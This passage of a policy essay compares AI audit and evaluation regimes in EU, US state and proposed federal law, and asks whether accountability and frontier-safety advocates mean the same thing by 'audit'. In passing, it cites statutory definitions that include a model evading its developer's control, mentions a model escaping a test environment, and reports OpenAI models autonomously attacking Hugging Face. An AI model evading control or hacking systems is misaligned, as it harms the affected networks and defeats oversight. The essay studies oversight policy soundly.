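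Article 37 lets platforms choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's old system let factories choose theirs. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that FTI Consulting was more critical of X than other auditors were of their clients, and that X replaced it with BDO. A company can have good reasons for changing auditors, but the Act's rules on fees and outside work don't stop it from choosing a more lenient one.

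Under the Commission's detailed rules, in the text published by Lexaris, audit findings are meant to inform its supervision. The Commission can impose a fine only after its own investigation, so a negative opinion doesn't bring one by itself. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a fine.

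### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act takes conformity assessment from EU product-safety law, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets legal requirements and then puts the CE mark on it. For high-risk AI, the requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Under Article 43, the developer of a hiring product checks its own quality-management system, technical documents and design process against these requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and enters the product in an EU database.

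The Act doesn't require an outsider to take part in the assessment, so the assessment is not an audit in the accountants' sense. It could meet Birhane and colleagues' looser definition if a separate team did it, but the Act doesn't require that either. Regulators can demand the developer's documents later, which gives the developer some reason to be careful.

Some systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. These include certain biometric systems and AI in products that already require outside assessment, such as many medical devices. For biometric systems, the notified body can examine the training and test data and, if other methods are insufficient, the model itself, including its parameters. This is effectively an audit, though it is not called one, and it gives the assessor deeper access than most frontier evaluators have had.

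New York requires an outsider to calculate a hiring tool's audit result but sets no standard the tool must pass. The EU does set requirements for hiring software, but the developer decides whether it has met them. That assessment happens before sale, so it can't include the shortlists an employer later produces with the product.

Article 27 of the AI Act separately requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to complete a "fundamental rights impact assessment", which is the organisation's own forecast rather than an audit. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. Before first using a system, the organisation must describe whom the system might harm and how the organisation would respond, then notify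 the regulator of the results.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported.

### Colorado gives up impact assessments

Colorado's legislators reconsidered their own law because of a wider concern about over-regulation, of which the EU's delay was one sign, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The 2024 act would have required organisations using high-risk AI to complete regular impact assessments and to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An organisation could have written its own assessments, so these would not necessarily have been audits, but the state's attorney general could have demanded to see them.

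Colorado's replacement law, SB26-189, drops the earlier law's duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and its impact assessments. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The remaining duties concern transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*).

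Someone reviewing a rejected applicant's case may notice that the software misread her work history, but can't tell from one case whether the software rejects women more often than men, because that requires comparing many decisions. A regulator or court might be able to make the comparison using the records that companies must keep, but the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

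## How frontier-model laws and proposals define an audit

Audit requirements in frontier-model bills have tended not to become law. California's legislature passed a yearly audit requirement in SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The state's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 without one, as did New York's RAISE Act. Illinois passed a yearly audit requirement in 2026, which applies from 2028.

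| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The developer's compliance with the bill | No audit required | The developer's compliance, including with its own framework | The model, for each serious risk | Not defined |
| Auditor | An outsider the developer hires | None | An outsider the developer hires, with "demonstrated competence" | Qualified outsiders the developer appoints | An outsider, with no stated qualifications |
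| Criteria | Duties set by the state | None for an audit; the company must follow its own framework | The act and the company's framework | Risk tiers the company defines | Internal standards, still to come |
| Access | Unredacted material, as needed | None guaranteed | Set by the act | "Appropriate" access | Not defined |
| Publication | A redacted report | How far outside evaluators took part | Set by the act | Reports to the EU's AI Office, and sometimes a public summary | None specified; a board committee reviews compliance |
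| Consequence | The attorney general could sue | Fines for breaking the law | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The developer decides on release, but the Commission can enforce the AI Act | None in law |

### The audit California nearly had

SB 1047 mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the bill's safety section. That section required a developer to be able to shut its model down completely, protect it from theft, and test whether it could cause "critical harm". The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

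This would have been called a compliance audit, but the auditor could not have done it from paperwork alone. Deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care requires judging whether its tests and safeguards were good enough.

The bill entitled the auditor to unredacted material and required a state agency to write binding rules for the audits. It required the lead auditor to sign the report and forbade auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in it. The developer would have published a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one. Most of these provisions resemble the rules for financial audits. But the developer would still have chosen and paid its auditor, as factories did in Gujarat.

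Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had little to do with auditing. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Accountability researchers had long made much the same point about models and systems.

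### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

SB 53 dropped the state's own safety duties and relied on disclosure. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. A July 2025 draft still required yearly audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

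Two requirements concerning outside scrutiny remain. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the developer's safeguards against those risks. The transparency report for each new model must also state how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can probably comply by saying so.

Similarly, an early version of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of further amendments, which brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

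There is a respectable argument for requiring only disclosure. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Once a developer publishes a framework, the attorney general can also enforce it.

But the attorney general first has to learn that a company broke its promise. The law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York had a clear way to check this. Whistleblowers help, and so do incident reports, which both states' laws provide for. Incident reports are more likely to reveal a model that escaped its test environment than a test the company promised and quietly skipped.

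### What Illinois requires, and from when

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). No American state will require a frontier developer to undergo such an audit before 2028.

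Lawyers have described what this audit examines in two ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it an audit of developers' compliance, as Latham & Watkins do, while DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of AI models and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) to "safety audits of frontier AI models". An auditor who took the first description literally might start by asking for the company's framework and the minutes of its safety meetings, while one who took the second literally would plan to spend months attacking a model.

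The compliance reading is more likely to be right. Before the governor signed the bill, Akerman wrote that auditors would determine whether developers were "actually adhering to their stated protocols". Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked companies against duties the state had written, whereas in Illinois the company writes much of the standard itself. An Illinois auditor could therefore report perfect compliance with an undemanding framework.

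The audit may still cover testing if the company's framework commits to it. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must address third-party evaluations, cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, among other things. If a company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for biological risks, the auditor has to check whether the laboratory did so and which version it tested. If the company promises only to "consider" outside testing, the auditor has far less to check.

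The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Latham & Watkins report that only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues think a moderately thorough frontier audit costs about the same amount, so a developer that cared only about money would lose little by skipping its first one. In practice, a company would also have to explain to customers and investors why it had broken the law.

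Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the act as part of a shift from disclosure towards verification. Other states are moving the same way, but more cautiously. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to develop standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing for IVOs.

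Illinois will therefore require an audit but will have no register of auditors. California will have one, although it will not require frontier developers to undergo an audit. Who must register in California depends on what the state counts as an AI audit. A broad definition could cover both a statistician who calculates impact ratios and a laboratory that tests for hacking ability. It might also cover university researchers whom nobody has hired, and people in that position produced the best-known accountability audits.

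### Which harms count as catastrophic

A compliance auditor looks for the risks that a developer has to manage, so the legal definition of catastrophic risk does a lot to set the scope of the work. Under SB 53, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

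- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Illinois act closely tracks the definitions in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

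SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" was vaguer than SB 53's list of harms. It covered "mass casualties", without giving a number, and at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes a model committed with little supervision. It also included other grave harms of comparable severity, so an auditor could have asked about a danger the legislature had not foreseen. SB 53's list has no such clause, which makes it easier to audit against, but a developer could leave a new kind of disaster out of its framework and still comply.

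The statutory threshold of 50 people is low by the standards of frontier-safety research. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of deaths, while an accident at one chemical plant could meet the threshold. But the definition is also narrow, because many small harms don't add up to one incident. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to 5,000 people in separate conversations, those cases wouldn't be counted together.

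In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack without a person directing it, which is one of the acts the definition lists. Nobody reported 50 injuries or $1 billion in losses. But the definition covers risk as well as actual harm, so an auditor could reasonably ask whether the same models might have caused damage on that scale in a different network.

### Who picks the verifier

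Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which companies opt in to verification by an IVO. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, expects companies to get in return a mark that customers can trust and "legal clarity". That phrase could mean anything from better-defined duties to a defence in court against claims by people the product has injured.

Fathom insists that IVOs should examine models with their own tools and methods, not only confirm that a developer does what it said it would. By this standard, the Illinois audit is closer to what Fathom calls a "transparency audit", which Fathom considers insufficient.

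Connecticut authorised a voluntary IVO pilot in May 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal institute CAISI would license IVOs to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. An IVO that found an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene.

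Anthropic and OpenAI published their own proposals at about the same time. Fathom compares the three on who chooses the assessor, what CAISI would define, and what the government could do about a bad result.

| Proposal, mid-2026 | Who assesses | What CAISI sets | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | An IVO licensed by CAISI | Safety outcomes | Seek an injunction or penalties in court |
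| Anthropic | Qualified evaluators, with licensing and pooled funding | Safety outcomes | Block or deter deployment |
| OpenAI | An auditor the developer hires | Audit methods only | Advise |

Fathom has an interest in this comparison because it has spent two years developing the IVO model and judges the others by how closely they resemble it, but the contrast it draws is still useful. OpenAI's proposal has the same party choose the auditor as Illinois does. Anthropic's includes safeguards against developers seeking out a lenient evaluator, although pooled funding alone wouldn't prevent this if developers could still choose the evaluator.

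Anthropic's position has since changed, and what it means by independent evaluation depends on the date of the proposal. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic then promised to rewrite that wording. A month later, Amodei called for government power to block risky training.

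By early December, members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, so Illinois could keep its audit requirement.

The proposals differ in how much they would require of an assessor. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act uses independent verification organizations (IVOs) but sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is unclear what an IVO's approval would prove. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas Anthropic hosts METR's team voluntarily. The draft would also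 make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The prospects for a federal law are uncertain. Duball reported at the end of September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

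### Safety outcomes or audit methods

Suppose an auditor tests whether a model can complete a particular step in making a biological weapon. A method standard might specify 300 independent attempts, with the safety filters off and a fixed set of tools. If the model fails every time, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is no higher than about 1%. An outcome standard would determine whether 1% is acceptable. With only a method standard, two competent auditors should report similar figures, but the developer can still decide whether the rate is acceptable.

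New York City's bias-audit law sets a method standard. Fathom prefers outcome standards for frontier models because they define what "safe enough" means. Its argument is persuasive when a release could endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

An outcome is only useful as a standard if someone can measure it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about which risks are most important. If a regulator announced today that no model may raise the yearly risk of a pandemic by more than one in a million, the outcome would be clear, but no auditor could say whether a model met it. A regulator could start by setting standards for methods and add limits for particular tests as evidence accumulates,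 but it would need to set a date for adding them, because otherwise it might never do so.

OpenAI's own playbook of 29 May complicates the idea of a standard test by stressing that a model's abilities depend on the "harness", meaning the tools, memory and budget that an evaluator gives it. Fathom compares testing the model alone to crash-testing an engine without the car. Accountability researchers make a similar case for auditing whole systems. But OpenAI is interested in what the complete system could do in capable hands, while an auditor of a hiring product would want to know what an ordinary recruiter does with it.

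### External evaluation under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice uses "external evaluation" to mean outside testing of a model, which is narrower than an audit of the company. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to testing them internally. To qualify, evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience testing models and be able to keep confidential material secure.

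A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early and found nobody suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible because there are so few evaluators, but developers could come to rely on it routinely if they set terms that evaluators are reluctant to accept.

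The developer appoints the evaluators and sends their reports to the EU's AI Office, or explains why there are none. It publishes a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The evaluators contribute to the release decision, but the developer makes it, and the AI Office can question it.

The Code also asks signatories to give independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including versions with few safeguards, and not to take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules. This provision is unusual in a frontier-safety text and could give outside researchers some of the legal protection that accountability auditors have wanted since Sandvig and colleagues raised concerns about American anti-hacking law. However, the developer still sets the criteria for applying.

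Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page long. Its central sentence states that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Duball's summary mentions controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking, a board-level committee to review progress and, in broad terms, outside evaluation.

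The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the pact with the agreements that companies sign when the US government reviews foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Connor Martin, who wrote the piece and used to help negotiate such agreements, says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

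Trump called the accord "morally binding", but told reporters the same day that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", even though the plan relies on outside auditors. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a largely positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, with some questions still unanswered.

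The 3 December statement set deadlines, which addressed some of Martin's criticism. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. An outsider can check whether a company has met most of these deadlines.

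A company can meet the deadline for auditors by signing a contract, and Stan points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. Neither the accord nor the December statement defines independence, so a company could hire a firm that also sells it consulting. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls those auditors may examine are due, although an accountant would normally want to see the criteria before taking the job.

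### Where discrimination appears

The state laws' definitions of catastrophic or critical harm don't mention discrimination, and a large number of victims would not be enough to make it qualify. Suppose a frontier model in a popular hiring product wrongly rejected 100,000 women in a year. Their lost wages might exceed $1 billion, but lost wages are not obviously damage to property, the rejections were not a single incident, and ranking résumés is not among the model behaviors SB 53 lists. A compliance auditor in Illinois would therefore have no reason to check whether the model discriminated against women.

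Illinois's SB 315, the first American state law to mandate audits of frontier developers, may also stop the state's cities from mandating bias audits of hiring tools. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) remarks that SB 315 isn't a typical AI bill "focused on bias or consumer disclosures". According to Davis Wright Tremaine, however, it pre-empts local regulation of AI, which would probably prevent Chicago from passing its own version of New York City's law. A 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, but it doesn't require an audit.

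The accord's four points, as Duball describes them, cover capabilities, alignment, hacking and oversight, but not discrimination. The IVO proposals could cover more, because Fathom leaves open whether verification should extend beyond catastrophes to "harms to person and property", and would make it voluntary for those harms. But a rejected applicant has not been physically injured or lost property, so an IVO might need a third category of harm before it had any reason to examine her case.

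The EU's texts come closest to covering discrimination. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's effects on fundamental rights, which in EU law include freedom from discrimination, and a recital lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider. Signatories to the Code of Practice must consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide which risks to assess. But discrimination is not one of the four risks every signatory must evaluate, so an outside evaluator will test for it only if the developer first decides it is serious enough.

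## Do shared calls for independent audits hide a disagreement

In May 2025 Miranda Bogen warned at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, that everyone would agree auditing was important and then discover that "you only meant frontier models, I actually meant classifiers". A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as résumés into "interview" and "reject". Bogen had already heard at least two definitions of an audit that day, one about verifying facts on computer chips and another about verifying what companies do. She feared that lawmakers would pass rules that looked useful but accomplished little.

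Her worry amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. Both communities ask for independent audits.
2. They usually have different objects, auditors, access and beneficiaries in mind.
3. An audit that satisfies one community's request can fail the other's.
4. Their agreement is therefore partly an agreement in words only.

Both communities ask for independent audits. In their *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, and its co-signers request independent third-party audits for disparate impact in housing, jobs, credit, health care and several other areas. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to scrutinise frontier developers at least as rigorously as they do food supply chains and corporate accounts.

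The third step is just as well supported, because an employer's impact ratios and a test of a model's hacking ability measure unrelated things.

The second step is true of typical requests but not of everyone who makes them. Casper and colleagues, several of whom work on frontier safety, discuss both discrimination and dangerous capabilities in the same paper. Meanings also vary within each community. Buck, who works on frontier risks, notes that "third-party risk assessment" could refer to many different activities.

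### What remains without the word "audit"

*Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, offers a way to test the conclusion. A dispute is verbal if people agree on the relevant facts and differ only over how to describe them. Chalmers uses an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

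Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and have the parties look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. That disagreement must have been part of their original dispute. If they find such a sentence, the dispute has some substance. Otherwise, it was probably verbal, except in rare cases where the language has no other words for the issue.

He also mentions the reverse case, in which people accept the same sentence only because they understand a key word differently. We can adapt the test to that case by banning the word "audit" and checking whether the two communities still agree. Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that people who learn their dispute is merely verbal should declare it over. Learning that an agreement is merely verbal is instead a reason to start a discussion.

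When the algorithmic-accountability community calls for independent audits, it roughly wants outsiders to measure whether software used in decisions about jobs, homes, loans or benefits disadvantages a protected group. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on RFI Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the findings should be public and that companies should have to remedy any civil-rights risks. The frontier-safety community wants outsiders to check whether a leading developer's statements about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards.

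These two requests are compatible, but supporting one doesn't commit anyone to the other. This is easy to miss because both use the word "audit."

The agreement is partly real, since both communities think a company should not be the only judge of its own products. They also use the same metaphor. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other civil-society groups said that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Freedman and Hadfield made the frontier-safety case in Fortune (2026) under a headline about labs grading their own homework.

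The shared call for independent audits has some substance, because developers have asked for less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims "where appropriate" and to support its internal teams' work. A company could accept that description and still decide for itself when an outside assessment is appropriate.

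Chalmers also points out that the same sentence can be a verbal matter between one pair of people and a substantive one between another. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), where Bogen works, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, both signed the civil-rights letter and have also supported outside checks on frontier developers. If both say "we need independent audits", they probably agree in substance. The same sentence may hide a great deal of disagreement between a speaker who cares only about catastrophes and one who cares only about hiring.

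### Differences of meaning, priority and belief

Some of the differences are only about what "audit" means, and Chalmers's remedy for those is to replace the word with numbered versions. "Audit-1" could mean measuring how a system's decisions affect different groups, and "audit-2" could mean checking a developer's claims about safety. People can then say which of the two they want instead of arguing about whether METR "really" audited a model.

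Stanford HAI reports that several speakers at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop in October 2024 asked for shared terminology, but Lauren McIlvenny, a security specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, urged people to fix problems instead of arguing about definitions. Her advice suits engineers who have already identified a fault. It is less useful to people writing a law or a contract, where the meaning of a word can decide whether someone has kept a promise, as Chalmers observes. He cites the Monty Python sketch in which a customer pays for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire external auditors could face a similar dispute over whether the work they commissioned counts as an audit, and the text they signed would not settle it.

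Differences of priority are harder to remove. People who agree on every definition can still disagree about the claim "If Congress passes only one requirement next year, it should be for checks on frontier models", so the claim passes Chalmers's test.

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) made the accountability side's case in September, after warnings from the heads of frontier companies had dominated the news for two weeks. They argue that lists of AI risks look objective but result from human choices about what to name, measure and address. When people treat risk as a technical property of models, they favour technical fixes over rights and remedies, and some harms get attention before others.

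A frontier-safety researcher can accept all of this and still put catastrophes first. A pandemic could kill millions and nobody could reverse it, so even a small chance of preventing one may be worth more than a fairer hiring product. The accountability side can reply that discrimination is already happening, that auditors know how to measure it, and that the people it harms have waited a long time for help. Better evidence about the size of each risk would narrow this disagreement, but people would still differ over how to weigh a certain harm against an unlikely disaster.

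The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights reports that 75% of people in its own survey wanted companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that their systems do not discriminate. Support for that requirement doesn't show how people would rank it against others, so public opinion doesn't settle whether shared calls for audits hide a disagreement either.

The communities compete more directly for legislators' time, space in official guidance, journalists' attention and donors' money than for auditors. A statistician who calculates impact ratios usually can't judge a model's instructions for growing a virus, and a virologist would add little to a bias audit.

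One factual disagreement is whether tests before release predict what happens afterwards. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that benchmarks, company demonstrations and short-term tests reveal little about real-world performance or how effects differ between groups. Frontier evaluators rely heavily on such tests because they are trying to prevent disasters and can't wait for one to happen.

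But the two communities' positions in this disagreement overlap. The proposed AI Civil Rights Act, an accountability bill, would also require checks before launch. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 6356*, a company would first have to assess whether its algorithm could plausibly cause harm and, if so, hire an independent auditor to evaluate it fully. Organisations using the algorithm would then assess its impact every year. On the frontier side, Brundage and colleagues want monitoring to continue after release.

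People also disagree about whether to trust an auditor paid by the company it audits. The Federation of American Scientists objects that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations by companies themselves or by vendors they have selected. Yet the AI Civil Rights Act would have companies hire their own auditors, as the Illinois law on frontier developers does. Supporters of both therefore face the same problem and could use the same evidence to address it, such as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

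### The safe-harbor letter of March 2024

The texts that members of both communities have signed show how they handle these differences. Signers of the earliest, an open letter, asked AI companies for a "safe harbor", meaning a promise not to punish outside researchers who test their products in good faith. The letter had over 100 signers soon after its release, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), and the Federation of American Scientists later put the number at over 350.

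The companies' terms of service banned many of the tests that researchers wanted to run. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the letter, reports that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. It adds that researchers had an incentive to choose milder tests to avoid trouble, and that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to make it easier to get into its access programmes.

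They proposed two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbor.** The company would not sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws.
- **A technical safe harbor.** The company would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. It could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

Longpre and colleagues specify who gets protection and on what conditions, but they deliberately don't limit which harms researchers may study. Their proposal covers any flaw, including every kind of output that the company's terms prohibit. They mention bias, hate speech and privacy leaks alongside weapons of mass destruction. A researcher who studies whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice would get the same protection as one who tries to extract instructions for a nerve agent.

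The safe harbor proposal covers only products that are already public. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* says that people also call this kind of work third-party "algorithmic audits", which is the accountability community's usual sense of "audit". A safe harbor would not give a frontier evaluator an unreleased model or a developer's internal documents, or give an accountability auditor an employer's hiring records. The two communities could agree on the proposal partly because it left out the access each of them needs most.

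The signers DailyAI names lean towards the accountability side. They include the journalist Julia Angwin, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and Deb Raji, who has worked on many of the field's best-known audits. DailyAI also names Percy Liang, who evaluates large models at Stanford. The paper's 23 authors say their expertise covers red-teaming, safety, privacy, security and law. ARVA, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, supported the letter, citing the Algorithmic Justice League's work on "bug bounties" (rewards for reporting flaws). It hoped that voluntary protections would help companies learn to fix the flaws people report.

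OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing protections to research on "model vulnerability" and "academic model safety". But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of the seven leading developers it assessed offered comprehensive protection.

### The embedding letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedding evaluators inside frontier companies has a broader set of prominent signers. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo from the frontier side, and Joy Buolamwini, Rumman Chowdhury and Bogen from the accountability side. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the safe-harbor paper, also signed. All signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their organisations.

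The signers agree in some detail on how evaluators should work, including their independence, access and right to publish. They say much less about what evaluators should look for. They want companies to embed several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas", but the letter doesn't list those areas or name anyone to choose them. A company could meet this condition by hosting one team each for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, without anyone examining discrimination.

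It could also choose more broadly. The letter calls for evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm, and an early use of the AEF-1 standard it links to is a mental-health evaluation by Transluce. Buolamwini and Kokotajlo can therefore both sign in good faith while expecting different teams to do the evaluations. The letter concerns companies that develop frontier models, so an employer that uses one of those models to rank applicants would not have to admit evaluators.

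The signers acknowledge that embedding should complement, not replace, broader access for independent researchers and greater public transparency. That leaves room for the kind of outside work the safe-harbor letter would protect.

### Who decides when there isn't room for both

Many people would say the two kinds of audit complement each other, so the difference in meaning does little harm. Bogen partly agrees. She told her audience that no single method can achieve every goal, and that it is pointless to ask which is better without first asking "better at what?" Evidence from one kind of audit can also improve the other, for example when a bias found in a hiring product leads a developer to repair the model.

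But audits complement each other only if both happen. In September 2026 CDT warned that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could neglect the AI harms that most affect people. A dispute over federal guidance shows how this might happen. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, has been drafting voluntary guidance on evaluating language models. The National Fair Housing Alliance complains in *Civil Rights Standards are Mandatory in a Federal AI Policy* that the draft leaves out civil-rights principles.

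The Alliance, CDT and other groups asked the institute to require tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact, and to encourage benchmarks for areas such as housing, lending and employment. They argued that organisations would otherwise measure narrow capabilities rigorously and gain false confidence in systems that nobody had tested for discrimination. One document could cover both capability and discrimination tests, but the institute's staff decide whether it does.

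Accountability advocates can lose an audit requirement even in a bill that has little to do with frontier safety. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Civil Society Organizations Urge Markup Delay for Privacy Bill* describes how more than 50 groups asked a House committee to restore civil-rights protections and algorithmic-auditing provisions to the American Privacy Rights Act. In Illinois, frontier safety may compete more directly with accountability audits, because the state's frontier law would probably stop Chicago from imposing its own bias-audit requirement.

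Another reply is that an audit of the whole company can serve both communities. An auditor with access to a developer's staff and records could ask both how the company tests for weapons risks and how it handles complaints of discrimination. This would be an improvement on testing models alone. However, an auditor with a few months and a fixed budget cannot cover everything, and whoever writes the scope decides what to leave out.

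In Illinois, the audit's scope depends on a framework that the developer writes and a definition of catastrophic risk that does not mention discrimination. Embedded evaluators would cover "priority" areas that the host company may well choose. A company-wide audit serves both communities only if its scope explicitly includes the harms that concern each of them, and even then it does not cover employers that use the model.

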